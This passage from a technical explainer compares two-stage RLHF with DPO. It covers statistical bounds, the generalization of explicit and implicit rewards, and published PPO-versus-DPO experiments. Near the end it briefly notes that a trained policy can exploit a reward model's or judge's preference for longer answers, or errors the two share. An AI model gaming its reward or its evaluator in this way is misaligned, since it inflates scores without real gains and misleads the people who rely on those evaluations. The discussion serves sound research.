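DPO has no separate estimate of the mix. It fits the overall win rate of a, so with unlimited comparisons it behaves as if D were 0.374, but its variance is only 4.1/n. It comes closer than RLHF to the best policy in the class until n reaches about 2,600, or about 1,400 if RLHF has unlimited unlabeled prompts. At those sample sizes both methods are within 0.001 of the best policy in the class, so the differences are tiny.

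**Users send a different mix of prompts from the one annotators saw.** In the same example, suppose only 30% of users' prompts favor a. With unlimited comparisons on the original mix, DPO chooses a with probability 0.68, and RLHF on labeled prompts does so with probability 0.69. The best probability for these users is 0.31, and the two methods fall short of the optimal objective value by 0.14 and 0.15. RLHF with unlabeled prompts from these users closes the whole gap. The change in mix would not matter if the policy could respond differently to the two kinds of prompt.

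All three examples assume that the reward class contains the true reward. In the example by Shi and colleagues where the reward class can only fit a reward of zero, stage two returns the reference policy on every prompt, so adding unlabeled prompts does not improve the policy.

### What did Li, Xu and Yu measure?

Li and colleagues tested the idea on small simulated contextual bandits, in which a policy sees a prompt and picks one response from a short list. They compared DPO with two forms of RLHF, one that trains the policy on the n labeled prompts and one that trains it on m new unlabeled prompts. Both forms average exactly over the policy's responses, which avoids sampling noise. All runs used a uniform reference policy and β = 0.01. Li and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds after dropping the best and the worst.

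In the linear problem, a prompt is a number s between 0 and 1 and there are four responses, numbered a = 0 to 3. The reward features are (a + 1)cos(πs) and sin(πs)/(a + 1), with true weights 1 and 2. Annotators supply 20 comparisons. In the matched case the policy has the same features, and in the mismatched case the sine and cosine trade places. The other problem uses neural networks, with prompts of 50 numbers, ten responses and 50 comparisons. Its reward model and policy are separate networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The unregularized gaps were:

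| Problem | DPO | RLHF, n labeled prompts | RLHF, 10n unlabeled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, matched features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, mismatched features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

For scale, the uniform policy has a gap of 1.20 in the linear problem.

The matched row appears to contradict the equivalence of the two methods. The reward model ranked between 60% and 80% of its training pairs correctly, so the data were not separable and a finite best fit existed. All three columns should therefore be equal under exact optimization.

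The likely cause is the optimizer. Li and colleagues solved the reward regression with a convex solver but trained the policies using AdaGrad with a step size of 0.1. At β = 0.01, the ideal policy weights are 100 times the reward weights, or about 100 and 200. AdaGrad's steps shrink over time, and with a steady gradient it moves a weight by about 0.2√T in T steps, so reaching 200 would take about a million steps. Policies trained with different losses take different paths to such distant weights, so they will differ if training stops early. Li and colleagues conclude from this experiment that training on new data matters even with shared features, but the result probably reflects a difference in optimization instead.

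In the mismatched case, most of the improvement comes from scoring the policy's own responses on labeled prompts, which lowers the gap by 0.204. Switching to unlabeled prompts lowers it by another 0.014. Using 2n or 5n unlabeled prompts instead of 10n gives almost the same result, 0.268 and 0.265. In plots of the learned policies, DPO is close to the best policy near labeled prompts and worse elsewhere.

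The mismatched features account for only part of the remaining gap of 0.269. A log-linear policy with these features can come within about 0.08 of the best policy by moving from the fourth response through the third and second to the first as s increases. Reward error and unfinished training presumably account for the rest.

Unlabeled prompts made a large difference only in the neural problem, where they lowered the gap from 0.323 to 0.197 with 100 prompts and to 0.186 with 500. That fits the first case above. With only 50 labeled prompts in 50 dimensions, a flexible policy network has few examples to learn from when responding to other prompts.

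Li and colleagues also give an error analysis, but it adds little support. Their Proposition 1 bounds the gap by twice the largest reward error plus twice a prompt-sampling error, with an added response-sampling error for methods without a reward model. They define the prompt-sampling error as a worst case over all reward functions with values between 0 and 1. When prompts are continuous, as in their experiments, one such function is 0 on the sampled prompts and 1 everywhere else, so the error is 1 for any m and the bound is useless. The proposition also sets β = 0, where the DPO loss is the same for every policy.

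### Do explicit rewards generalize better than implicit ones?

Training on unlabeled prompts helps only if the reward model is accurate on them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists strong generalization to new data as an advantage of explicit reward models, and describes DPO's implicit reward as performing poorly under distribution shift.

In an early test, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO policies trained on the same preference data, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. It measured how often each reward ranked a held-out pair correctly. On data like the training data, the explicit model won 52% of head-to-head comparisons, so the two were about even. On data from other sources, the explicit model won more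 than 90%, and the implicit reward lost 3 percentage points of accuracy on average and 7 at most. The explicit model was also better in a separate test with Gemma 2B, where both were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. This last test is the closest to the unlabeled-prompt setting.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a less uniform pattern. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained both kinds of reward with the same data and loss. Their average accuracies were:

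| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different math test set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

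The explicit reward is much better when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. When the subject changes, the implicit reward is better after training on chat, and both are close to chance after training on math. A developer who trained on math comparisons and then ran stage two on a million chat prompts would be optimizing nearly random scores with either reward.

Razin and colleagues attribute the effect of wording to how each reward uses tokens. Their clearest result, Theorem 2, is for one-token responses with frozen internal representations. There, a language model is exactly log-linear, with a separate block of weights for each token. The normalizing sum cancels in the DPO loss, so a comparison changes only the blocks of the winning and losing tokens. Two tokens that never occur in the training comparisons keep their original weights, so their implicit rewards stay equal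 and accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%. An explicit reward model applies one weight vector to a representation of the whole response, so it can rank unseen tokens if the network represents similar answers similarly.

The same comparisons cover the reward features but not the policy features. Stage two can then teach the policy about words that no annotator saw by scoring new responses, even to labeled prompts. This may be why new responses mattered more than new prompts in the linear experiments by Li and colleagues.

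In a further experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the whole network. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was correct about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit reward had learned to rank paraphrases in the wrong order.

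They also tested another explanation, that an implicit reward is less accurate because the same model must learn to write good responses. Their Theorem 1 shows that a policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the reference policy almost never produces a correct response, neither does this policy. They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit each point once. The implicit reward distinguished valid from invalid routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, but the policy it was derived from never produced a valid route.

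These studies measure ranking accuracy, which is only part of what matters in stage two. Razin and colleagues note that explicit rewards also separate responses by wider margins, which earlier work found helpful for reinforcement learning.

### Can DPO use unlabeled prompts too?

A developer can sample two responses to an unlabeled prompt from the current policy, label the pair with a reward model, and train on it with DPO. If the label is the win probability under the fitted reward, σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)), the DPO loss on that pair is lowest when the implicit reward difference equals the difference in r̂. If the policy class contains π̂ and the pairs cover every direction, the minimizer is π̂, the policy that stage two returns. DPO with these labels is therefore a form of two-stage RLHF that replaces PPO with a regression.

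The labels could also come from DPO's own implicit reward, which removes the need for a second model. If the labels are win probabilities, training on them doesn't change the policy in the log-linear case, because the policy already fits its own predictions. Labels that only name a winner make the policy more extreme. In the two-response example with 73 wins in 100 and β = 0.5, adding 100 self-labeled comparisons that a always wins raises π(a) from 0.88 to 0.98. Lowering β to about 0.27 would have the same effect without any new prompts.

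Lin and colleagues compared the two sources of labels. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, and then ran two rounds of DPO on a separate set of prompts, with labels from either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward. The scores are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

| Labels for the new prompts | Before training | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
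| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

With the same training method and original human labels, the new prompts added 3.8 points when an explicit reward model was used and 1.0 when the implicit reward was used. This supports using a separate reward model more directly than the accuracy studies do, but the result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and the gain nearly stopped after the first round.

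*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) describes other ways for direct methods to use unlabeled data. One method, SPA, generates responses to unseen prompts and labels them with the implicit reward, as in the lower row of the table. The paper's own method, SSPO, labels single responses as winning or losing according to a learned reward threshold, so it does not need pairs and can use ordinary datasets of prompts and answers.

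Synthetic labels also add a bias that collecting more of them does not remove. *DeDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to image generators, points out that pooling human and synthetic labels gives a biased loss whenever the two differ on average. Suppose response a wins 73 of 100 human comparisons with another response, and a reward model labels 900 more comparisons of the same pair, picking a 90% of the time. The pooled win rate is 88%, which raises π(a) from 0.88 to 0.98 at β = 0.5. The usual remedy in causal inference is to measure the labeler's average error on the human-labeled pairs and subtract it. This brings the estimate back to 73%, with the sampling error of 100 human comparisons.

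When the policy class does not contain π̂, PPO and reward-labeled DPO still differ, because PPO maximizes the penalized value while DPO fits win probabilities. In the one-weight example, unlimited prompts and a perfect reward model give π(a) = 0.69 with PPO's objective and 0.68 with DPO. The difference can be much larger. In Shi and colleagues' three-response example, the DPO loss kept the policy uniform even with exact labels. Apart from this difference, RLHF benefits from unlabeled prompts because it trains a reward model, and any method that trains one can benefit in the same way.

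## Do measured gaps between PPO and DPO match the theory?

Most published comparisons of two-stage RLHF with DPO use PPO for stage two, and *DDO-RM* (2026) describes PPO, or a related policy-gradient method, as the common choice. Each round of PPO scores responses from the current policy by their fitted reward minus β log(π/μ). A value network predicts this score from the text so far, and the advantage is the actual score minus the predicted one. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability by more than about 20% per round. A PPO run usually keeps four networks in memory (policy, reference, reward model and value network), while a DPO run needs two.

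The results proved so far make these predictions for such comparisons:

- The methods return the same policy if the reward and the policy share features and both methods reach their optimum.
- RLHF leads if the reward needs fewer features than the policy, and its lead grows as comparisons become scarcer.
- DPO leads if the reward model is too weak to express the true reward.
- The gap narrows as the recorded pairs cover more of what the policies produce.

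Whichever method leads, the result fits at least one of these predictions, so a single measured gap confirms none of them. A useful experiment changes one condition and tests whether the gap changes as predicted. Shi and colleagues match six published results to their theory, but in most cases another explanation fits at least as well.

### DPO's early lead

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO also compared it with PPO. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2 Large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO. In another experiment, on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over a reference summary about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%.

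Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO had a better trade-off than PPO even when PPO used the classifier itself as the reward. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs, but that can't explain this result. Poor optimization by PPO is the more likely cause.

### What changed when researchers tuned PPO?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reversed the ranking. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 comparisons of assistant replies, starting from a model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. They tested PPO, DPO and an iterative form of DPO that samples new responses from the policy, labels them with a learned reward model and trains on the result. They scored the models with GPT-4 and with an OpenAssistant reward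 model that they had not used in training.

| Method | OpenAssistant reward | GPT-4 verdicts against the SFT model: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 / 31 / 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 / 33 / 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 / 29 / 13 |

When GPT-4 compared PPO with DPO, PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. A 12-point lead is at least two standard errors from zero only if there are about 200 or more test prompts. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% to 28%, and an 8-point lead needs about 400 prompts to reach the same threshold.

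Iterative DPO closes 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO in OpenAssistant reward. Most of PPO's lead on this measure therefore comes from scoring fresh responses with a reward model, which DPO can also do. The remaining 37% could come from the difference between the two losses or from tuning.

Tuning PPO matters a great deal on harder tasks. Xu and colleagues found that PPO improves with advantage normalization, large batches, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. On HH-RLHF, the three changes together raised PPO's reward only from 0.706 to 0.718. On introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, they raised the share that CodeLlama 34B solved within five attempts from 18.0% to 44.4%. The SFT model solved 38.6% and iterative DPO 34.2%, so iterative DPO beat untuned PPO by 16 percentage points but trailed tuned PPO by 10. Theories stated in terms of sample size and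 dimension do not include batch size.

Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, which has more than 30,000 pairs with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one as preferred otherwise. In their main comparison, PPO and DPO both made Llama 2 7B much safer (99.5% and 95.8% safe responses), but PPO scored 1.69 for helpfulness while DPO scored −2.86.

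The helpfulness gap depends partly on the data. The DPO figures are identical to those of an earlier run in the same paper that excluded pairs with two safe responses, the only pairs whose labels recorded helpfulness. The run that kept those pairs and dropped only pairs with two unsafe responses scored 2.46 for helpfulness, though with 80.8% safe responses. PPO started from the same SFT model scored 4.47, with 99.6% safe responses. PPO still leads on both measures, but its helpfulness lead is much smaller than in the main comparison.

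Shi and colleagues cite this SafeRLHF table as evidence that RLHF beats DPO "with a perfect reward signal", but PPO used a learned reward model in that experiment. Xu and colleagues had a nearly perfect reward only in their programming experiments, where test cases checked each program.

**Programming.** On APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO learned from pairs labeled by the same tests. If the cause of PPO's lead is a policy class too small to contain the best policy, the lead should shrink as the policy grows. The results for introductory problems do not show this:

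| Policy | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO | PPO's lead over iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% | 8.5 points |
| CodeLlama 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% | 3.4 points |
| CodeLlama 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% | 10.2 points |

PPO's lead was also widest at 34B on the two harder levels. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because larger models write more correct programs to learn from, which may help PPO more than DPO.

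The experiment also can't test the finite-sample bounds. A correct program always beats an incorrect one, so the labels have none of the noise that the Bradley–Terry model describes. With such labels, the plain DPO loss can keep falling as the policy becomes more extreme, whereas PPO's objective has a finite solution. Iterative DPO was also at a disadvantage because, when the model produced no correct program for a prompt, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the winner, and the policy may have been very unlikely to write that solution.

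DPO's worst result came from CodeContests, a harder set, where it was trained on the correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. After one epoch of DPO, CodeLlama 34B solved 0% of the test problems and wrote many meaningless snippets. The SFT model solved 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. DPO's collapse to 0% resembles the late-training collapse that Agarwal and colleagues measured in a T5 model, and an estimation error that shrinks with n does not describe it.

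### Does better coverage narrow the gap?

The SafeRLHF runs are consistent with the prediction about coverage. Xu and colleagues found that DPO gave 55.4% safe responses and PPO gave 99.5% when both started from a Llama 2 7B model trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. After further supervised training on safe responses from SafeRLHF, which brought the model closer to the preference data, DPO reached 71.8% and PPO 99.6%, so the gap fell from 44 to 28 points. But supervised training on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so better coverage is not the only possible cause of the smaller gap. Four rounds of iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own responses, reached 99.9%.

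Theorem 4.1 of the same paper seems to give DPO an unavoidable disadvantage. It states that every policy PPO can return also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot return some of the policies that minimize that loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial, repeats the result. The theorem's proof uses three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison that the first response wins. DPO can return probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, but PPO cannot because the reference policy never produces the third response.

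This example, like the one by Song and colleagues, needs a response with a reference probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every finite response a positive probability. When every response has positive probability, RLHF can make the same mistake if its reward model overrates a response that annotators never compared. In practice, the methods differ in the values that a network gives to responses it has not seen, which the theorem does not address.

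In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too high, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

### A comparison with the same loss

PPO and DPO differ in their losses, optimizer settings and training data. Swamy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) removed some of these differences by using the DPO loss for both methods. Their two-stage method first fits an explicit reward model to 92,900 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. It then samples 25 summaries per post from a policy, ranks them with the reward model and trains on the best and worst as a pair. They call this online DPO, a form of two-stage RLHF with DPO in place of PPO.

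The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and had one extra linear layer. Swamy and colleagues consider this a relatively faithful version of the setting in which their theorems predict no gap. These are the percentages of posts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human one, averaged over three seeds:

| Pythia model | SFT | DPO | DPO, two epochs | Online DPO from the SFT model | Online DPO from the DPO model |
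|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 26.2 | 49.7 | 52.2 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
| 2.8B | 30.5 | 54.9 | – | 60.8 | 59.4 |

The two-stage method leads by about 6 points with the same starting model and number of gradient steps. The wider score margins of explicit reward models, which Razin and colleagues discuss, cannot explain this lead because online DPO uses only which response won.

Swamy and colleagues describe the training data as the only change between the two methods, but other things changed with it, including the label noise. The human labels are noisy, while the reward model's labels always favor the response it scores higher. Such labels make the policy more extreme, as in the earlier self-labeling example, so its true reward can increase without any new information.

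Online DPO also measured the KL penalty from whichever policy produced the samples. If the second round starts from the DPO policy and uses the same reward, it returns a policy proportional to μ · exp(2r̂/β), the same policy a single round would give at half the KL weight. In the two-response example with 73 wins in 100 and β = 0.5, this raises π(a) from 0.88 to 0.98. Swamy and colleagues also multiplied the online reference model's logits, the scores behind its token probabilities, by ten to match their sampling temperature of 0.1. So a fixed β of 0.05 regularized the two methods by different amounts. They sampled test summaries at a temperature of 0.01, which reduces the effect of a sharper policy but may not remove it.

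Their check without GPT-4o suggests that optimization was incomplete. They computed an objective that combines the fit to the human comparisons with the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. A round of online DPO improved the offline DPO policy on this objective, so either offline training had not finished or the offline loss had not controlled the KL penalty. The gain from a second epoch of offline DPO suggests that training had not finished.

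### Is the reward simpler than the policy?

Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to judging a response being simpler than writing one. If a network needs fewer examples to learn simpler functions, it will find a simple reward model first. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that RLHF is equivalent to maximum likelihood over this smaller set, provided that the policy class contains the optimal policy for each simple reward. The restriction to this set corresponds to a reward dimension below the policy dimension in the log-linear setting. They rely on earlier work on neural networks for the claim that training finds a simple reward, which the theorem doesn't show.

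They tested the explanation in several ways.

**Model size.** Shi and colleagues drew up to 25 summaries from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. When a 6.9B model wrote the summaries, reward models with 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters gave nearly the same win rates. Larger writing models did better than smaller ones. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that a policy needs more capacity than a reward model. The similar win rates do suggest that a small network can express this reward. But the advantage of larger writing models doesn't show that the smaller policy class lacks the best policy, because the test involved no policy training and larger language models already write better summaries after supervised training.

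**Form of the reward.** They compared three rewards trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons: an explicit reward model, a sum of token log-probabilities without a reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward. The explicit model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and DPO's implicit reward was the least. They also used each reward to pick the best of several samples, and as the number of samples grew, the win rates came to follow the same order. Of their experiments, this one is closest to the theory because it compares the rewards without a policy optimization step. It still doesn't separate sampling error from misspecification, because a sum of token log-probabilities may be unable to express the reward however many comparisons it is trained on.

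Shi and colleagues also cite Razin and colleagues' accuracy measurements as evidence that DPO learns rewards less well. Those results were mixed, because DPO's implicit reward was more accurate on math and code after training on chat.

The explanation predicts a smaller gap when writing is easy. Swamy and colleagues cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5 and asked for two-word summaries. DPO won 21.9% of the comparisons, and a further round of online DPO won 23.2%. That 1.3-point lead is less than two standard errors even if GPT-4o judged all 6,550 test posts. But a policy that writes two words is also much closer to a log-linear policy that picks one response from a list, where shared features imply no gap, so both accounts predict this result. The data source also changed along with the length, because GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training summaries, wrote the reference summaries and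 judged the winners.

In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human summary that the model could not see. DPO scored 0.354. Adding a round of online DPO gave 0.352, and a second epoch of offline DPO gave 0.358. Shi and colleagues cite this as support for their result that online DPO cannot help when the policy class is too small. But that result requires a reward model that can express the true reward, which was difficult here because predicting the overlap requires knowing the hidden summary. A poor reward model explains these scores better.

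### Does the gap grow when comparisons are scarce?

If the methods differ because of sampling error, cutting the data to a quarter should double the gap at a 1/√n rate and quadruple it at a 1/n rate. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their dataset and found a roughly constant win-rate gap of 10 to 12 points, wider than the 6 points in their main comparison from the same starting policy. The scaling may not carry over exactly from rewards to win rates, but a fixed difference in dimension predicts a gap that grows as the data shrinks, which doesn't match these results.

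They argue that the result fits their explanation. With more data, the reward model may become more complex but remain simpler than the policy, and the gap would vanish only with far more comparisons than the dataset contains. That may be true, but then their data could not have contradicted the explanation. Stronger labels, a different effective β or an optimizer that stops early would also produce a constant gap.

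The results at smaller scale are closer to the theory. In the GPT-2 experiments of Shi and colleagues, explicit reward models beat DPO's implicit reward as the dataset shrank from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000. The experiment did not measure the policies trained on those rewards.

The data of Swamy and colleagues also bear on coverage. In one experiment they replaced the human comparisons, which involved summaries from many policies, with pairs sampled from the SFT model and labeled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from the SFT model then lost its lead and only matched offline DPO. Coverage theory predicts this when the pairs come from the reference policy, although the labels changed as well. Online DPO starting from the DPO policy, which had moved away from the data, still improved on offline DPO.

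### Other differences between the runs

Developers often train reward models on more varied comparisons than they use for DPO. A PPO lead would then reflect the value of the additional labels, which DPO could also use.

**Extra prompts.** *Unpacking DPO and PPO* treats improved reward models and the choice of policy training prompts as separate factors in PPO's performance. Shi and colleagues cite one of its results, for the Tulu 2 models, as a case where a good reward model lets RLHF beat DPO. Better reward data or better prompts could produce the same lead without any difference in model classes. In the summarization task, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the supervised data, and the win rate barely changed.

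Reward models and language-model judges can both favor longer answers, and PPO can exploit this preference. PPO's 42 to 30 lead over DPO corresponds to odds of 1.4. If longer answers raised PPO's odds of winning by 40%, length alone would explain the whole lead, even if the answers were equally good. The summarization experiments limit this problem by capping responses at 53 tokens. A chat comparison needs matched lengths or a win rate adjusted for length.

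RLHF can appear better than DPO when the judge shares the reward model's errors. Suppose two responses have equal true reward, but both the reward model and the judge overrate response a by 0.5. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, RLHF raises π(a) from 0.50 to 0.73. The judge's average score rises by 0.12, but the true reward does not change. DPO trained on labels without that error would stay at 0.50 and get a lower score from the judge.

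PPO's lead over DPO on HH-RLHF looks very different depending on the judge. Measured by the OpenAssistant reward model, PPO's gain over the SFT model was 2.4 times DPO's. With GPT-4 as the judge, wins minus losses against the SFT model were 45 points for PPO and 37 for DPO, a ratio of 1.2. The two scales are not directly comparable.

### What have newer comparisons and models added?

Swamy and colleagues list comparisons in which online methods beat offline ones, all from 2024. The October 2026 tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still cites the figures 42, 28 and 30 from Xu and colleagues' contest to support its statement that DPO can trail RLHF. Liu and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that the ranking depends on model expressiveness, data availability and misspecification. The main advance since 2024 is Swamy and colleagues' controlled comparison of offline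 DPO with a two-stage method other than PPO.

Evidence from deployed models is also indirect. Swamy and colleagues write that the most capable models almost always use the two-stage procedure, and cite reports on GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. Llama 3 is a poor example because Meta's researchers used DPO for the final preference training, and wrote that PPO needed more compute and did worse, especially on instruction following. They did use a reward model to choose responses for supervised training, so the procedure mixes the two approaches.

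Newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learn through reinforcement learning on their own responses. For R1, DeepSeek relied heavily on rewards that a program can compute, such as whether a math answer is correct. This kind of training doesn't fit a reward model to noisy comparisons, so its success is weak evidence of how efficiently RLHF and DPO use preference data.

### Why can't the bounds be evaluated for a neural network?

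For a neural network, as in the earlier LLaMA 7B example, the values of d_R and d_P in the formulas √(d_R/n) and d_P/(βn) depend on which weights are counted. The 1.4B Pythia model represents each position in the text by 2,048 features. If its layers stayed frozen, a reward model would train 2,048 weights and a policy would train one weight for each pair of a feature and a vocabulary entry, or about 103 million. With 92,900 comparisons and β = 0.05, the RLHF term would be 0.15 and the DPO term about 22,000.

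But Swamy and colleagues trained all the weights, so both models have about 1.4 billion parameters. The RLHF term is about 120 and the DPO term about 300,000, both too large to be informative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Counting all the weights gives hardly any difference in dimension, whereas the other way of counting predicts an enormous advantage for RLHF.

Coverage is just as hard to evaluate. The factor Λ is uninformative when there are fewer comparisons than weights, and the features change during training, so coverage differs between the start and the end. The win rates against human summaries also do not measure the regularized gap that the bounds describe.

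The relevant dimension is probably the effective dimension, the number of directions in which label noise can change the trained model. It can be much smaller than the number of weights, and it depends on the starting checkpoint, the learning rate and when training stops. A reward model and a DPO policy of the same size can also have different effective dimensions, which is a more plausible explanation for the advantage of explicit rewards than the number of weights.

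### Which experiment would isolate the statistical effect?

A frozen reward model can serve as the true reward, as in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. The experimenter draws pairs of responses from the reference policy and samples each pair's preference label from the Bradley–Terry model. They train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint, for several values of n between, say, 1,000 and 100,000.

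A first comparison can leave out PPO. For each test prompt, the experimenter draws a fixed pool of 64 responses from the reference policy and computes both fitted rewards for each response. On this pool, the best policy for a reward r̂ gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), so it can be computed without reinforcement learning. The pool's regularized gap, β KL(π̂ ‖ π*), can be computed exactly because the true reward is known. This would compare both methods on the same prompts and responses, with the same β.

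The curves against n would distinguish several explanations:

| Result as n grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both gaps fall like 1/n, with one a constant multiple of the other | A difference in effective dimension |
| One gap levels off above zero | A model class that cannot express the reward |
| The gaps agree on the pool, but PPO and DPO policies differ | Stage two or the behavior of DPO outside the pool |
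| The lead stays constant when labels are exact probabilities | Something other than label noise |

Replacing random labels with exact probabilities would control for noise. Varying the sizes of the reward model and the policy separately would test whether a small policy causes the gap, and drawing pairs from another model would test the effect of coverage. Another check would use a frozen network with one shared linear head for both the reward and the policy's log-ratio over the pool. The change of variables proves that the two methods must agree in this setting, so any difference would come from the optimizer.

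The same experiment could measure the effective dimension d instead of using parameter counts. For small rewards and pairs drawn from the reference policy, the large-sample gap is about d/(βn), so βn times the measured gap estimates d. A gap of 0.02 with 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1 would imply an effective dimension of 20. If the estimate for each method stayed stable as n changed, the linear theory would describe that network usefully. If it kept growing with n, the theory would not apply at those sample sizes, regardless of which method performed better.
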